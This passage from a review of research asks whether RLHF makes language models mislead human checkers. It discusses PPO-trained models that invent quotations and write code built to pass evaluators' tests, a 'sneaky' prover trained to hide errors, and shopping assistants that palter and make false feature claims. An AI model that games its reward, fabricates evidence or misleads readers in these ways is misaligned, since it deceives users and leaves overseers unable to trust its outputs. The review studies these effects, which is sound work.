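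To keep the comparison fair, the false acceptance rates in the table cover only questions that both versions got wrong. On the reading task, this means that both versions defended the same wrong option, but programs can be wrong in many ways. In one example, the program written before PPO passed 58.3% of the official tests and the one written afterwards passed only 26.8%, yet the later program passed every test the evaluator wrote. In another, the earlier program passed no official tests and the later one passed 26.8%. The 18-point rise for programming therefore reflects changes both in what was wrong with the code and in how hard the code was to check, either of which would mislead someone who relies on a few quick tests.

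Careless checking doesn't seem to explain the results. Evaluators didn't know which version had produced an output, and none of them judged the same question twice. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes with both versions. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on programs from the post-trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. A paired test across evaluators gave p-values of 0.003 for both reading comparisons and 0.049 for programming. The programming result is the weakest statistically, and it rests on only ten evaluators.

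### What the evaluators found convincing

The reasons evaluators gave with each verdict suggest what changed after PPO. On the reading task, both versions of the model made up evidence, but the earlier version's evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. On a question about redirecting money toward open-access journals, both versions chose the wrong answer, that publishers would end up with more funds. The earlier version argued loosely that publishers could spend subscription income on other things. The later version produced what looked like quotations from the passage, with named researchers and an estimated gain of $16 billion a year for the US economy. This evidence has little to do with publishers' funds, but the evaluator cited the statistics as the reason for agreeing.

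The earlier version also contradicted itself more often. In one case it began by defending option A and ended by defending option B, which the evaluator noticed. After PPO, the arguments defended one option throughout, and their faults were more often subtle errors about cause and effect. They also quoted the passage selectively, which is hard to catch even with the passage at hand because the quotations are accurate.

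Programs became harder to read after PPO. The incorrect ones had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so evaluators who couldn't follow the logic wrote three to five tests instead. Incorrect programs from before PPO typically failed the first test, while later ones could pass them all. The later programs were also less likely to contain the mistakes evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

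After the model was trained with PPO, evaluators on the reading task marked more of its wrong answers as certainly right. On the programming task, they mostly moved to 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard. The pay scheme for programming discouraged them from choosing "unsure", so these figures are only a rough guide to what they believed.

### When the reward is correctness

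If the flawed reward caused these changes, a perfect reward should prevent most of them. Wen and colleagues tested this by retraining the models and rewarding them only for choosing the right option or passing every official test. They repeated the human evaluation on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false acceptance rate rose much less than with the original rewards.

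On the reading task, evaluators often chose "unsure". The reward depended only on the chosen option, so the model had no incentive to write better arguments, and most of them were unconvincing. An unconvincing argument is safer than a persuasive wrong one, but it also kept readers from getting the full benefit of the more accurate answers. On the programming task, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched the facts more closely. They check the program itself rather than an argument for it, so rewarding correct programs also improves what they check.

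The comparison supports the previous section's reward-gap explanation and shows that PPO itself doesn't make a model misleading. But it doesn't offer developers an easy remedy, because they use human judgement mainly for questions where nobody has a list of right answers.

### How far the result extends

The experiment differed from ordinary use in several ways. Both models had seven billion parameters and are now old. A 5,000-token passage takes perhaps a quarter of an hour to read, so evaluators with three minutes had to rely on the model's argument. More time would probably have lowered the false acceptance rate, though many chatbot users spend less than three minutes on an answer and have no passage to check it against. The evaluators also knew that they were supposed to find errors and that about half of the answers could be wrong, which should have made them more suspicious than a typical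 user.

Having only two options makes the reading task easier in one way, since an evaluator who doubts the model's answer knows the alternative. It also limits evaluators to a yes-or-no verdict. Wen and colleagues point out that evaluators might be harder to fool if they gave more detailed feedback, and that the study didn't vary how skilled the evaluators were.

The programming reward is also a simplification. It predicted people's verdicts fairly well, but two easy tests give a much cruder signal than a reward model trained on many people's judgements, and they are more likely to reward programs that are correct only on simple inputs.

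### A dispute about the training setup

A more serious objection is that the models weren't given the full stories during training. While trying to build on the experiment, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found two problems in its published code. The code cut each story off after 482 tokens during training, about a tenth of the average length. They had GPT-4o compare the cut and full stories, and it judged that 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered. The reward models received no story, and scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself.

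Under these conditions, training could hardly have improved accuracy on most questions, because the model had to guess and the reward model could score only how plausible the argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training with the general reward, the model ended up giving the same letter about 98% of the time. The published model from before PPO already answered "B" 88.5% of the time, which the original researchers hadn't known.

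This makes it harder to classify the study as a natural-error design. If a model always picks the same letter and then argues for it, the study is much closer to an assigned-side design, in which chance assigns the side. The invented quotations also look less surprising, since a model that has seen only the first page of a story has little else to use as evidence.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward and three main changes. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, gave both the model and the reward model the full story, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during PPO, whereas it had fallen from about 52% to about 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but removed the full stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the stories account for most of the gain.

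In that last run, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, and they conclude that the reward hacking had disappeared. This definition of reward hacking is demanding because it requires accuracy to fall. The original worry was that approval would rise without correctness, and a model whose accuracy stays close to chance while its arguments improve would still fit that description.

The original researchers replied that they limited the information deliberately. People checking a model's work often can't read all of the source material, and the judges in an earlier debate experiment on QuALITY couldn't see the full text either. They also consider truncation common in practice, since widely used training software does it and many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They maintain that the deception was unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.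 Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions these restrictions, and that the judges in the debate experiment had other help in working out which arguments were true.

The objection is persuasive on accuracy. A developer who wanted a model to answer questions about stories would let it read them, so the finding that PPO barely improved correctness on the reading task is probably weak evidence about training in which the model can learn the answer. The objection is less decisive on the false acceptance rate, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation. The original evaluators had the real passage and still accepted many more wrong answers after PPO. It is unknown whether the same would happen with a model that had read the story.

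Even if it did, the improved accuracy might outweigh it. Suppose the false acceptance rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original experiment, while accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. The misled rate would fall from 24% to 20%. It would rise only if readers accepted more than about 85% of the remaining errors. Those errors would probably be on harder questions, so a rate that high is possible, but it would take a larger increase than the original study found.

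The programming experiment has a milder version of the same problem. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions exceeded the 384-token limit and lost their ending, and the model's programs were also limited to 384 tokens. This may have favoured dense code, which is harder to check. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain the programming model, so the size of this effect is unknown.

They also agree that training on human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead, and that systems in public use have already shown the effect when developers trained them on user feedback. They doubt only that this experiment shows how strong the effect is when the feedback comes from paid annotators, as in standard RLHF.

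### Accurate solutions that are hard to check

Rewarding correctness made models less misleading in the experiment above, but it can make their reasoning harder to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems and rewarded them only for the right final answer. Accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

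The researchers showed 75 contractors solutions from before, during and after this training, and gave them 45 seconds to judge each one. They later excluded four contractors whose verdicts were no better than chance. Each contractor saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each stage. Contractors judged solutions from later in training more slowly and less accurately. Their accuracy dropped most on problems that the model couldn't solve reliably, where a user would most need to notice a mistake.

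Readers' verdicts can become less accurate without more users being misled. With equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, the share of correct verdicts is $(t + 1 - f)/2$, where $t$ is the share of right solutions that readers accept and $f$ is the share of wrong solutions they accept. Accuracy therefore falls if $f$ rises or $t$ falls. A reader who rejected every solution as unintelligible would score 50% and never be misled. The researchers report only overall accuracy for this comparison, which shows that the solutions became harder to check, but the false acceptance rate is unknown.

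The role of the reasoning may explain why this result differs from the correctness-reward result in the previous experiment. The reading model chose an option and then argued for it, so a better choice didn't require a different argument. The maths model had to reason its way to the answer, and training could favour any text that led to right answers, whether or not a person could follow it.

### Training against a weaker checker

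Kirchner and colleagues tried to keep solutions readable by adding a second, much smaller model, the *verifier*, meant to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The larger model, the *prover*, is prompted to play one of two roles. The "helpful" prover should write a correct solution that convinces the verifier, and the "sneaky" prover should write an incorrect one that is equally convincing.

Training alternates between the two models. First the verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones, using solutions from the original prover and from all earlier rounds. Then the prover trains against this verifier with PPO. Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role. The reward is

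$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it doesn't} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The prover is supposed to write correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect ones in the sneaky role. It gains most from a highly convincing solution that fits its role and can lose most from a highly convincing one that doesn't. After each round, the verifier trains again on a mixture that includes the newest sneaky solutions, so that the same tricks stop working.

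The method is meant to teach the helpful prover to write solutions that even a weak verifier can recognise as correct. It worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced gibberish, and when the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become harder to fool. The researchers say that poorly chosen training settings could also explain these failures.

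People became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions over the training rounds. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to check as those from before training, and its answers were considerably more accurate. They were still less accurate than those of the model trained only for correctness, a loss that the researchers call a "legibility tax". It may be avoidable if one model reasons in whatever way gives the best answer and a second model then writes a readable justification.

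The sneaky prover's early errors were easy to spot, but later ones were smaller. One problem was how two flatmates should split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet when a $50 gallon of paint covers 400. The correct quotient is 2.875, which means three gallons and $75 each. The sneaky solution set out every step clearly but gave the quotient as 3.25, which rounds up to four gallons and $100 each. People's accuracy in judging such solutions fell over the rounds.

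This last finding is weak because it comes from a pilot study with ten contractors who judged the rounds in order over a month. Practice should have made them better at spotting errors, so it can't explain the decline, but fatigue could. The same pilot tested a prover with no assigned role, rewarded only for convincing the verifier, which is the version most similar to ordinary RLHF. People's accuracy on its solutions didn't change significantly across three rounds. Because the pilot was small and people judged the rounds in order, this result can't rule out an effect.

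Results for the sneaky prover are also not directly comparable with results for a model after RLHF, because the prover's training rewarded wrong answers and its prompt told it to include a subtle flaw. Its success shows that it can mislead people. The helpful prover is more relevant to ordinary use. Its results show that training for convincingness can make solutions easier to check, provided the reward also depends on correctness and the checker keeps learning from attempts to fool it. This method needs a reliable test of correctness for every training problem, which ordinary RLHF usually lacks.

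### Training for customer satisfaction

Chandna and colleagues' distinction between annotators and users matters in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, speech meant to influence people and made without regard for its truth. The researchers compared Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. Both models acted as shopping assistants. A customer could see the prices of three products and asked whether any had a certain feature. The assistant had further information about the products.

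The researchers prepared three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios. In one the cheapest product had the feature, in another it didn't, and in the third the assistant didn't have enough information to tell. A separate language model then classified what the assistant had claimed. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature.

| What the assistant's information showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
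|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Llama-2-7b changed in much the same way. Its false claims about missing features rose from 18.8% to 70.9%. In one conversation, a customer wanted an OLED television. Before RLHF, the assistant replied that two of the sets had no panel type listed and the third wasn't OLED. After RLHF, it said that the first two could offer deeper blacks and more vivid colours, which sounds like OLED and has no basis in the product information.

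A simple accuracy test would have caught this, unlike in the reading experiment. The share of Llama-3-8b's claims that matched its information fell from 71% to 44%, averaged over the three versions. The study counts what the assistant claimed, not how many customers believed it, so it doesn't give a false acceptance rate. But customers in these scenarios could see only the price, so they had little chance of noticing an error.

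The researchers also tested whether the models had lost track of the facts. They asked each model a multiple-choice question about the product and used the probability it gave to an answer as an estimate of its belief. They then measured how closely its claims followed this estimate:

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the estimated belief and the claim. The "Bullshit Index" is close to 0 if claims depend strongly on belief and close to 1 if the two are almost unrelated. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. The models' answers to the multiple-choice questions changed much less than their claims to customers, which suggests that training mainly affected what they told people. However, probabilities on a multiple-choice question are only a rough measure of belief, and different wording might change them.

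A second part of the study counted four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers ("weasel words"), claims without evidence, and *paltering* (giving a false impression with statements that are literally true). All four became more common in the shopping conversations, with paltering rising by 57.8% and unsupported claims by 55.6%. Meanwhile, more than 80% of responses received the highest satisfaction rating. On two other sets of questions, about product advice and politics, the increases were only about 4–10%. The models and the shopping scenarios came from the same earlier project, so the larger increases in the shopping conversations may be partly specific to the kind of conversation used in training.

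OpenAI's o3-mini did this rating, and the researchers compared its labels with those of people in two studies with 1,200 and 300 participants. It matched the majority verdict in 70–90% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of people agreed. But people seldom agreed that strongly. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was between 0.03 and 0.18. The counts of misleading language are therefore weaker evidence than the claims about product features, which the researchers could check against a known fact.

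Liang and colleagues estimated which kinds of language did the most harm by relating each kind to the value of the products that evaluators chose after the conversation. Before RLHF, paltering (misleading people with true statements) and unsupported claims were associated with similar losses (0.49 and 0.58 on the study's scale). After RLHF, the loss associated with paltering rose to 0.89, while the figure for unsupported claims hardly changed. These are associations within each set of conversations, and paltering may be more common when the product is already poor, so some of the loss could have occurred without it. If the estimate is roughly right, checking each statement for truth would miss the most harmful kind of misleading answer.

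## Larger and smaller models: their errors and whether people notice them

The worked examples so far assume that a model answers every question. In practice, models sometimes refuse, change the subject or produce text that isn't an answer, and none of these gives the reader a wrong answer. The misled rate is therefore $wf$, where $w$ is the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly and $f$ is the false acceptance rate.

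When models can leave questions unanswered, a larger model can give both more right answers and more wrong ones. Suppose a small model gets 40% of questions right and 20% wrong, and leaves 40% unanswered, while a larger one gets 60% right and 35% wrong, and leaves 5% unanswered. If readers accept 30% of the wrong answers from either model, the small model misleads them on 6% of questions and the larger one on 10.5%.

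Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found this pattern in 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, from the BigScience scientific collaboration. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and the researchers left out those that use external tools or advanced reasoning techniques. The results therefore describe an older generation of models, but the study is still useful because it includes many sizes of the same model, with and without post-training.

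### Wrong answers in place of no answer

The models worked on five kinds of task:

- adding numbers of up to 100 digits;
- unscrambling words of 3 to 20 letters;
- naming the largest city within a given distance of another;
- answering science questions, from basic to graduate level;
- transforming information, for example by shortening the talks in a conference schedule and moving everything else forward.

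Each question came in 15 wordings, which produced about 4.2 million responses. The researchers wrote scripts to sort these into right, wrong and *avoidant*. Avoidant responses include refusals and text that doesn't answer the question.

Larger and more heavily post-trained models gave more correct answers. They also avoided far fewer questions, but gave wrong answers to many of the questions they no longer avoided. Avoidance fell drastically between the smallest GPT-3 model and text-davinci-003, a later model trained with RLHF, and almost disappeared in GPT-4. The change was smaller in the LLaMA family.

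Models without post-training mostly "avoided" questions by producing text that nobody could interpret as an answer, so their higher rate of avoidance wasn't a sign of greater caution. After post-training, more of the remaining avoidance consisted of statements that the model didn't know, which is an improvement. But there was much less avoidance overall, and it hardly increased on harder questions, where it would have been most useful.

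Zhou and colleagues also report wrong answers as a share of all responses that aren't right. This share can rise even when a model gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones. A model with 50% right, 30% wrong and 20% avoidant responses scores 60%, while one with 80% right, 18% wrong and 2% avoidant responses scores 90%. The share of wrong answers among all responses is a better guide to how often readers may be misled. The larger models in the study did no better on that measure either.

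### Separating size from post-training

As noted earlier, comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 doesn't isolate size, but other models in the study allow cleaner comparisons.

| Comparison | Parameters | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 models without post-training | 0.35 to 175 billion | Size; each model learned from 300 billion tokens |
| BLOOM models without post-training | 0.56 to 176 billion | Size; the largest saw about 5% more text |
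| LLaMA 2 models without post-training | 7, 13 and 70 billion | Size; each learned from 2 trillion tokens |
| BLOOM and BLOOMz | Six matched pairs | Supervised fine-tuning on many tasks |
| LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 2 Chat | Three matched pairs | RLHF and safety training |

Post-training had the clearer effect. Zhou and colleagues found that post-trained models avoided questions much less and gave many more wrong answers than the others. BLOOMz had no preference optimisation, so if it fits this pattern, imitation alone is enough to make a model answer when it would do better not to. This is plausible because fine-tuning examples normally contain an answer. Zhou and colleagues add that developers have usually penalised hedging during post-training.

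As models got larger, the share of wrong answers rose considerably among those without post-training and didn't fall among post-trained ones, even though the post-trained models' share of right answers rose. If readers accepted the same proportion of errors from every model, larger models without post-training would mislead people more often than smaller ones, and larger post-trained models would mislead them at least as often as smaller post-trained ones.

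That conclusion depends heavily on the questions. The researchers deliberately included items that no model of the time could handle, such as sums of 100-digit numbers, and a small model that replies to these with gibberish does no harm. On everyday questions that both models try to answer, higher accuracy does mean fewer errors. The researchers also plotted the trend against total training computation, an imperfect measure of model size, and pooled model families that learned from very different amounts of text.

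### Easy questions and human checkers

For a reader without time to check every answer, the apparent difficulty of the question is an obvious guide to which ones to check. Zhou and colleagues tested how good a guide it is. They first asked people how likely others would be to fail at each kind of question, and used the replies to put all five tasks on one difficulty scale from 0 to 100. Unscrambling "efe" scored 18, and unscrambling a 16-letter word scored 97.

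Models got more questions wrong as difficulty rose, so people's expectations had some value. But no model family had a level of difficulty at which errors disappeared across the tasks. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear improvement on easy ones. The wording of a question also affected accuracy. One model failed at "Add 3913 and 92" but succeeded at "3913 + 92 =", a difference that no user could be expected to anticipate. Post-training made models less sensitive to wording but did not remove the problem.

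In a second study, people labelled model responses as right, wrong or avoidant, or said they were unsure. The most dangerous mistake, taking a wrong answer for a right one, was rare enough to ignore only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams. Both are simple to check. For an anagram, anyone can compare the letters of the answer with those of the puzzle. On the other tasks, people recognised hard questions but still accepted many wrong answers to them. Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers* reports that volunteers typically accepted between 10% and 40% of wrong answers.

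This is lower than the 41–70% that Wen and colleagues found on their reading task, but we can infer little from this difference about which models are more misleading. Wen and colleagues' evaluators chose between two options and couldn't read the whole text, whereas these volunteers could say they were unsure and, on some tasks, check the answer themselves.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that relying on human oversight is hazardous where the truth is critical. The figures support this for members of the public, but most of the participants weren't experts, and someone checking answers in their own field would probably catch more errors.

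The main paper shows how model size affects $w$, the share of wrong answers, but not how it affects $f$, because it splits the human results by task and difficulty, not by size. None of the human studies reported here compares small and large versions of one model. A good test would show readers answers from, say, the 7-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA 2 Chat, using only questions that both got wrong in the same way, so that differences in difficulty don't distort the comparison.

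### Newer models

The evidence on later models is thinner. After the paper came out, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of examples in which o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B failed at easy tasks, answered questions beyond their ability or gave different answers to different wordings. The two o1 models reason at length before they answer, so reasoning didn't remove the problem entirely. The researchers call the examples anecdotal. They picked cases that went wrong, so the examples can't show how common such failures are.

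Desmarais (2025), in *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?*, reports on tests of ten popular chatbots by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. About one answer in three contained false information, more than in 2024. NewsGuard attributed the increase to chatbots no longer declining to answer when they lacked information. Zhou and colleagues described the same shift from not answering to answering wrongly in models a year or two older. But a chatbot can change in many ways within a year, so the increase can't be attributed to size or to any one stage of training.

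A model can also warn readers without refusing to answer, by giving its level of confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that current models are still overconfident on average, though reasoning models gave more nuanced confidence estimates than other models. Those estimates could help readers, but only if readers see and act on them.

### How sure readers are

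Models often have better information about their own errors than their explanations convey. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured this difference with GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions, and with GPT-4o mini on trivia.

For multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the probability the model gave to its top option as its confidence in that answer. They then had the model explain the answer. A participant saw the question and the explanation and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. For trivia questions, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". In the first experiment, 122 people each judged 40 answers. The researchers spread the questions evenly over levels of model confidence, which made the set harder than usual,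 and the models got only 50–63% right.

The table shows how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Each figure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| | Model's own confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
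| GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The AUCs in the table can be converted to the $d'$ of the first section with $d' = \sqrt{2}\,z(\text{AUC})$, under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory. Readers of GPT-3.5's answers had a $d'$ of about 0.3, compared with nearly 1 for the model's own confidence. Readers with a $d'$ of 0.3 who accept 80% of right answers will also accept about 70% of wrong ones. Since GPT-3.5's accuracy was 55%, only 58% of the answers they accepted would be right. If they could use the model's own confidence, 68% would be right.

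Readers of the multiple-choice explanations were also too confident overall. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, their estimates differed from the actual share of right answers by about 29 percentage points on average, and people who thought they knew the subject were no more accurate.

### Longer explanations

A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the confidence stated in the model's explanations (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and their length (long, short, or a single sentence without reasons). For GPT-3.5, the median length was 115 words for long explanations and 34 for short ones.

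Readers' confidence fell with each step in the model's wording from "sure" to "not sure". They were also more confident after a long explanation than after a short one, and least confident when they saw no reasons. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. On the measure used in the table, they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, and there was moderate statistical evidence that the two were equal. Both scores are low, probably because the researchers had the model express each level of confidence whether or not it was justified.

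Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people were reading superficially and treating length as a sign of quality. If preference optimisation makes answers longer because people like them that way, readers will accept more answers, both right and wrong, without getting better at telling which are which. Larger models would have the same effect if they wrote longer answers, although this experiment didn't compare model sizes.

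The researchers also suggest that once a model has written down an answer, it continues with text that fits that answer, which tends to support it. If so, a model would sound sure of its errors even without RLHF. They tested neither this explanation nor the one based on preferences, and both could be true.

When the wording of explanations matched the model's confidence, readers' confidence followed accuracy more closely and better separated right answers from wrong ones. The researchers estimated this by keeping only the judgements in which the wording happened to match, such as when a low-confidence answer came with "not sure".

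People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, however. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. A warning can give readers a reason to doubt an answer, but it doesn't supply a better one. It would still prevent a false belief if readers were free to leave the question open or look up the answer.

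People sometimes accept a wrong answer even when they have the chance to look further. In a small study by Kim and colleagues, participants used ChatGPT to answer questions. Its first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine of them. That is too few cases to give a reliable rate, but the errors arose naturally in real conversations.

### Medical advice from accurate models

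Readers in the studies above judged a finished answer. People with a medical problem also have to describe it, which is another possible source of error. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024.

Each participant read up to two of ten scenarios and imagined being the patient. They chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. A participant's list counted as right if it included at least one condition from the doctors' list. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home,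 and most of them used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, such as that of the National Health Service.

| | Model alone: right level of care | Model alone: names a relevant condition | Model names one in conversation | Relevant conditions listed per participant (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
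| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
| Control group | – | – | – | 0.55–0.67 |

With any of the three models, at most 34.5% of participants' lists included a relevant condition. The control group's odds of listing one were 1.76 times as high. Across all groups, participants chose the right level of care about 43% of the time, and no model's users differed significantly from the control group. GPT-4o alone was 16 percentage points more accurate than Llama 3 alone, but its users didn't share this advantage. All groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

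The table shows that relevant conditions were lost at two points. During the conversation, the models named a relevant condition 18 to 32 percentage points less often than when they were given the whole scenario. Afterwards, participants left out relevant conditions that the model had mentioned, a further drop of at least 31 points for every model. Command R+ named a relevant condition most often in conversation, but its users listed the fewest.

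Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to see what went wrong. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. This is partly a failure of the models, because doctors ask about symptoms and don't expect patients to know which ones matter.

Other conversations contained misleading advice. Twice, a model began with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones after the user gave more detail. Twice, a model focused on a term that had little to do with the problem, such as "Saudi Arabia". In the most serious case, two users described a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but the responses told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Some users noticed mistakes and steered the conversation away from them.

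So missing information was more common than the errors the researchers counted, but 30 conversations are too few to estimate the share of each precisely. The researchers also don't say how many of the 30 participants went wrong for each reason.

The second loss is harder to attribute. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were on the doctors' list. Participants named an average of 1.33, of which 39% were on the list. Their choices were therefore only slightly better than a random draw from the model's suggestions, which is about what we would expect if they were as poor at telling right answers from wrong ones as the readers in Steyvers and colleagues' study. But some participants may have written down less than they understood, since they had little reason to be thorough. The loss is therefore an upper limit on how many people overlooked or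 rejected good advice.

The control group makes the result more informative than a false acceptance rate alone, but the comparison doesn't measure persuasion in the sense of $f - b$, because people in the control group had help from other sources. The result shows that these chatbots were no better than the sources people already use, and worse for identifying the condition.

It also shows again that a model's accuracy on questions reveals little about how well its users do. For some conditions, the models scored above 80% on medical licensing exam questions, while fewer than 20% of their users succeeded at their own task. The three models come from different developers, so comparing them can't show an effect of size. They are also two years old. Newer models may ask better questions, but only a new trial with real users would show how much this helps.

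### Showing people the reasoning

Reasoning models produce a long working text, called a *reasoning trace*, before they answer. Palod and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary of this trace. Showing users the full trace might help them find the faulty step behind a wrong answer, or the extra text might just impress them.

Raw reasoning traces are hard to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), 100 people each rated one kind of text: traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, summaries of them, explanations written afterwards, or correct reasoning generated by an algorithm. They gave the raw traces 3.33 out of 5 for being free of major gaps, and the other three between 4.26 and 4.72. A summary can therefore make the reasoning look more complete than the raw trace does.

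Palod and colleagues tested whether this affects what people believe. Their participants were five groups of 25 high-school graduates, and each person judged four right and four wrong answers to exam problems. The problems were too hard for them to solve but not too hard to follow, and they earned 25 cents for each correct verdict. The table's figures for wrong answers and $d'$ follow from the paper's reported precision and recall.

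| Shown with the question | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 0.2 |
| Answer and reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 0.6 |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 0.3 |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% | 0.5 |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 0.5 |

The paper's figures give only weak support to its conclusion that traces persuade people without informing them. Compared with the answer alone, the trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by only 2, or about two of the hundred judgements in each group. Persuasive accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. If anything, these participants judged better with the trace, though the groups are too small to be confident of that either.

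Two-sided arguments were the only addition that lowered acceptance of wrong answers by more than a point or so. Traces and summaries helped most when participants felt familiar with the problem, while two-sided arguments helped most when participants didn't think they could solve it. A trace may be useful mainly to people who can follow it well enough to find the mistake.

Even when a model's written reasoning contains an error, readers have to look for it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) showed people chains of reasoning with deliberate errors. Their trust in the model depended mostly on whether they agreed with its answer, and those who agreed more found fewer errors. When a step was missing, some assumed it was too obvious to mention. It is unclear whether agreement made people miss errors, because noticing an error would also make someone less likely to agree. Still, the finding suggests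 that showing the reasoning does little to protect readers who already find the wrong answer plausible.

An AI's written reasoning can also mislead readers who have relevant experience. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public made decisions about tutoring, some with an AI's suggestions and some without. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion made the wrong decision more often than people who didn't, and adding written reasoning increased these errors further. Highlighting the relevant passage in the text had no noticeable effect on errors. When the suggestion came with reasoning but no highlighting, tutors went wrong on 75% of the questions the AI got wrong and members of the public on 80%, a difference that could be due to chance.

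## People facing models that were told to persuade

In an assigned-side experiment, researchers tell a model which answer to defend, whether true or false. The results show how well the model can mislead people when told to, not how often it misleads someone who simply asks it a question. A model could persuade nearly everyone when told to lie and still rarely mislead people in ordinary use.

The results are still relevant to ordinary use, because someone who reads a fluent argument for a wrong answer usually can't tell whether the model made a mistake or was told to defend that answer. If wrong answers are harder to defend than right ones, readers have some protection in either case.

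### A quiz with paid persuaders

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* reports two experiments with money at stake on both sides. In the first, 888 people took a ten-question quiz with two options per question and earned money for right answers. Some worked alone, some chatted with one of 354 human persuaders, and some chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic. For each question, a random draw decided whether the persuader should argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned money when their partner chose the answer they were assigned. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and that its input might not help.

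Claude was more persuasive than the paid humans when arguing for either right or wrong answers, and its lead was larger for wrong ones. Quiz takers chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35.4% of the time when a person did. For right answers, the figures were 88.6% and 85.1%.

The second experiment used the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasting questions with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. It had no human persuaders, so the researchers compared DeepSeek with the human persuaders from the first experiment on the types of question that both experiments used. DeepSeek was about as persuasive as the humans when arguing for right answers and more persuasive when arguing for wrong ones (34.7% against 28.2%).

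The table shows quiz takers' accuracy. The last two columns apply the persuasion rate from the first section, $(f-b)/(1-b)$, to these figures. The first rate is the net share of answers that became right, out of those that would have been wrong without a persuader. The second is the net share that became wrong, out of those that would have been right.

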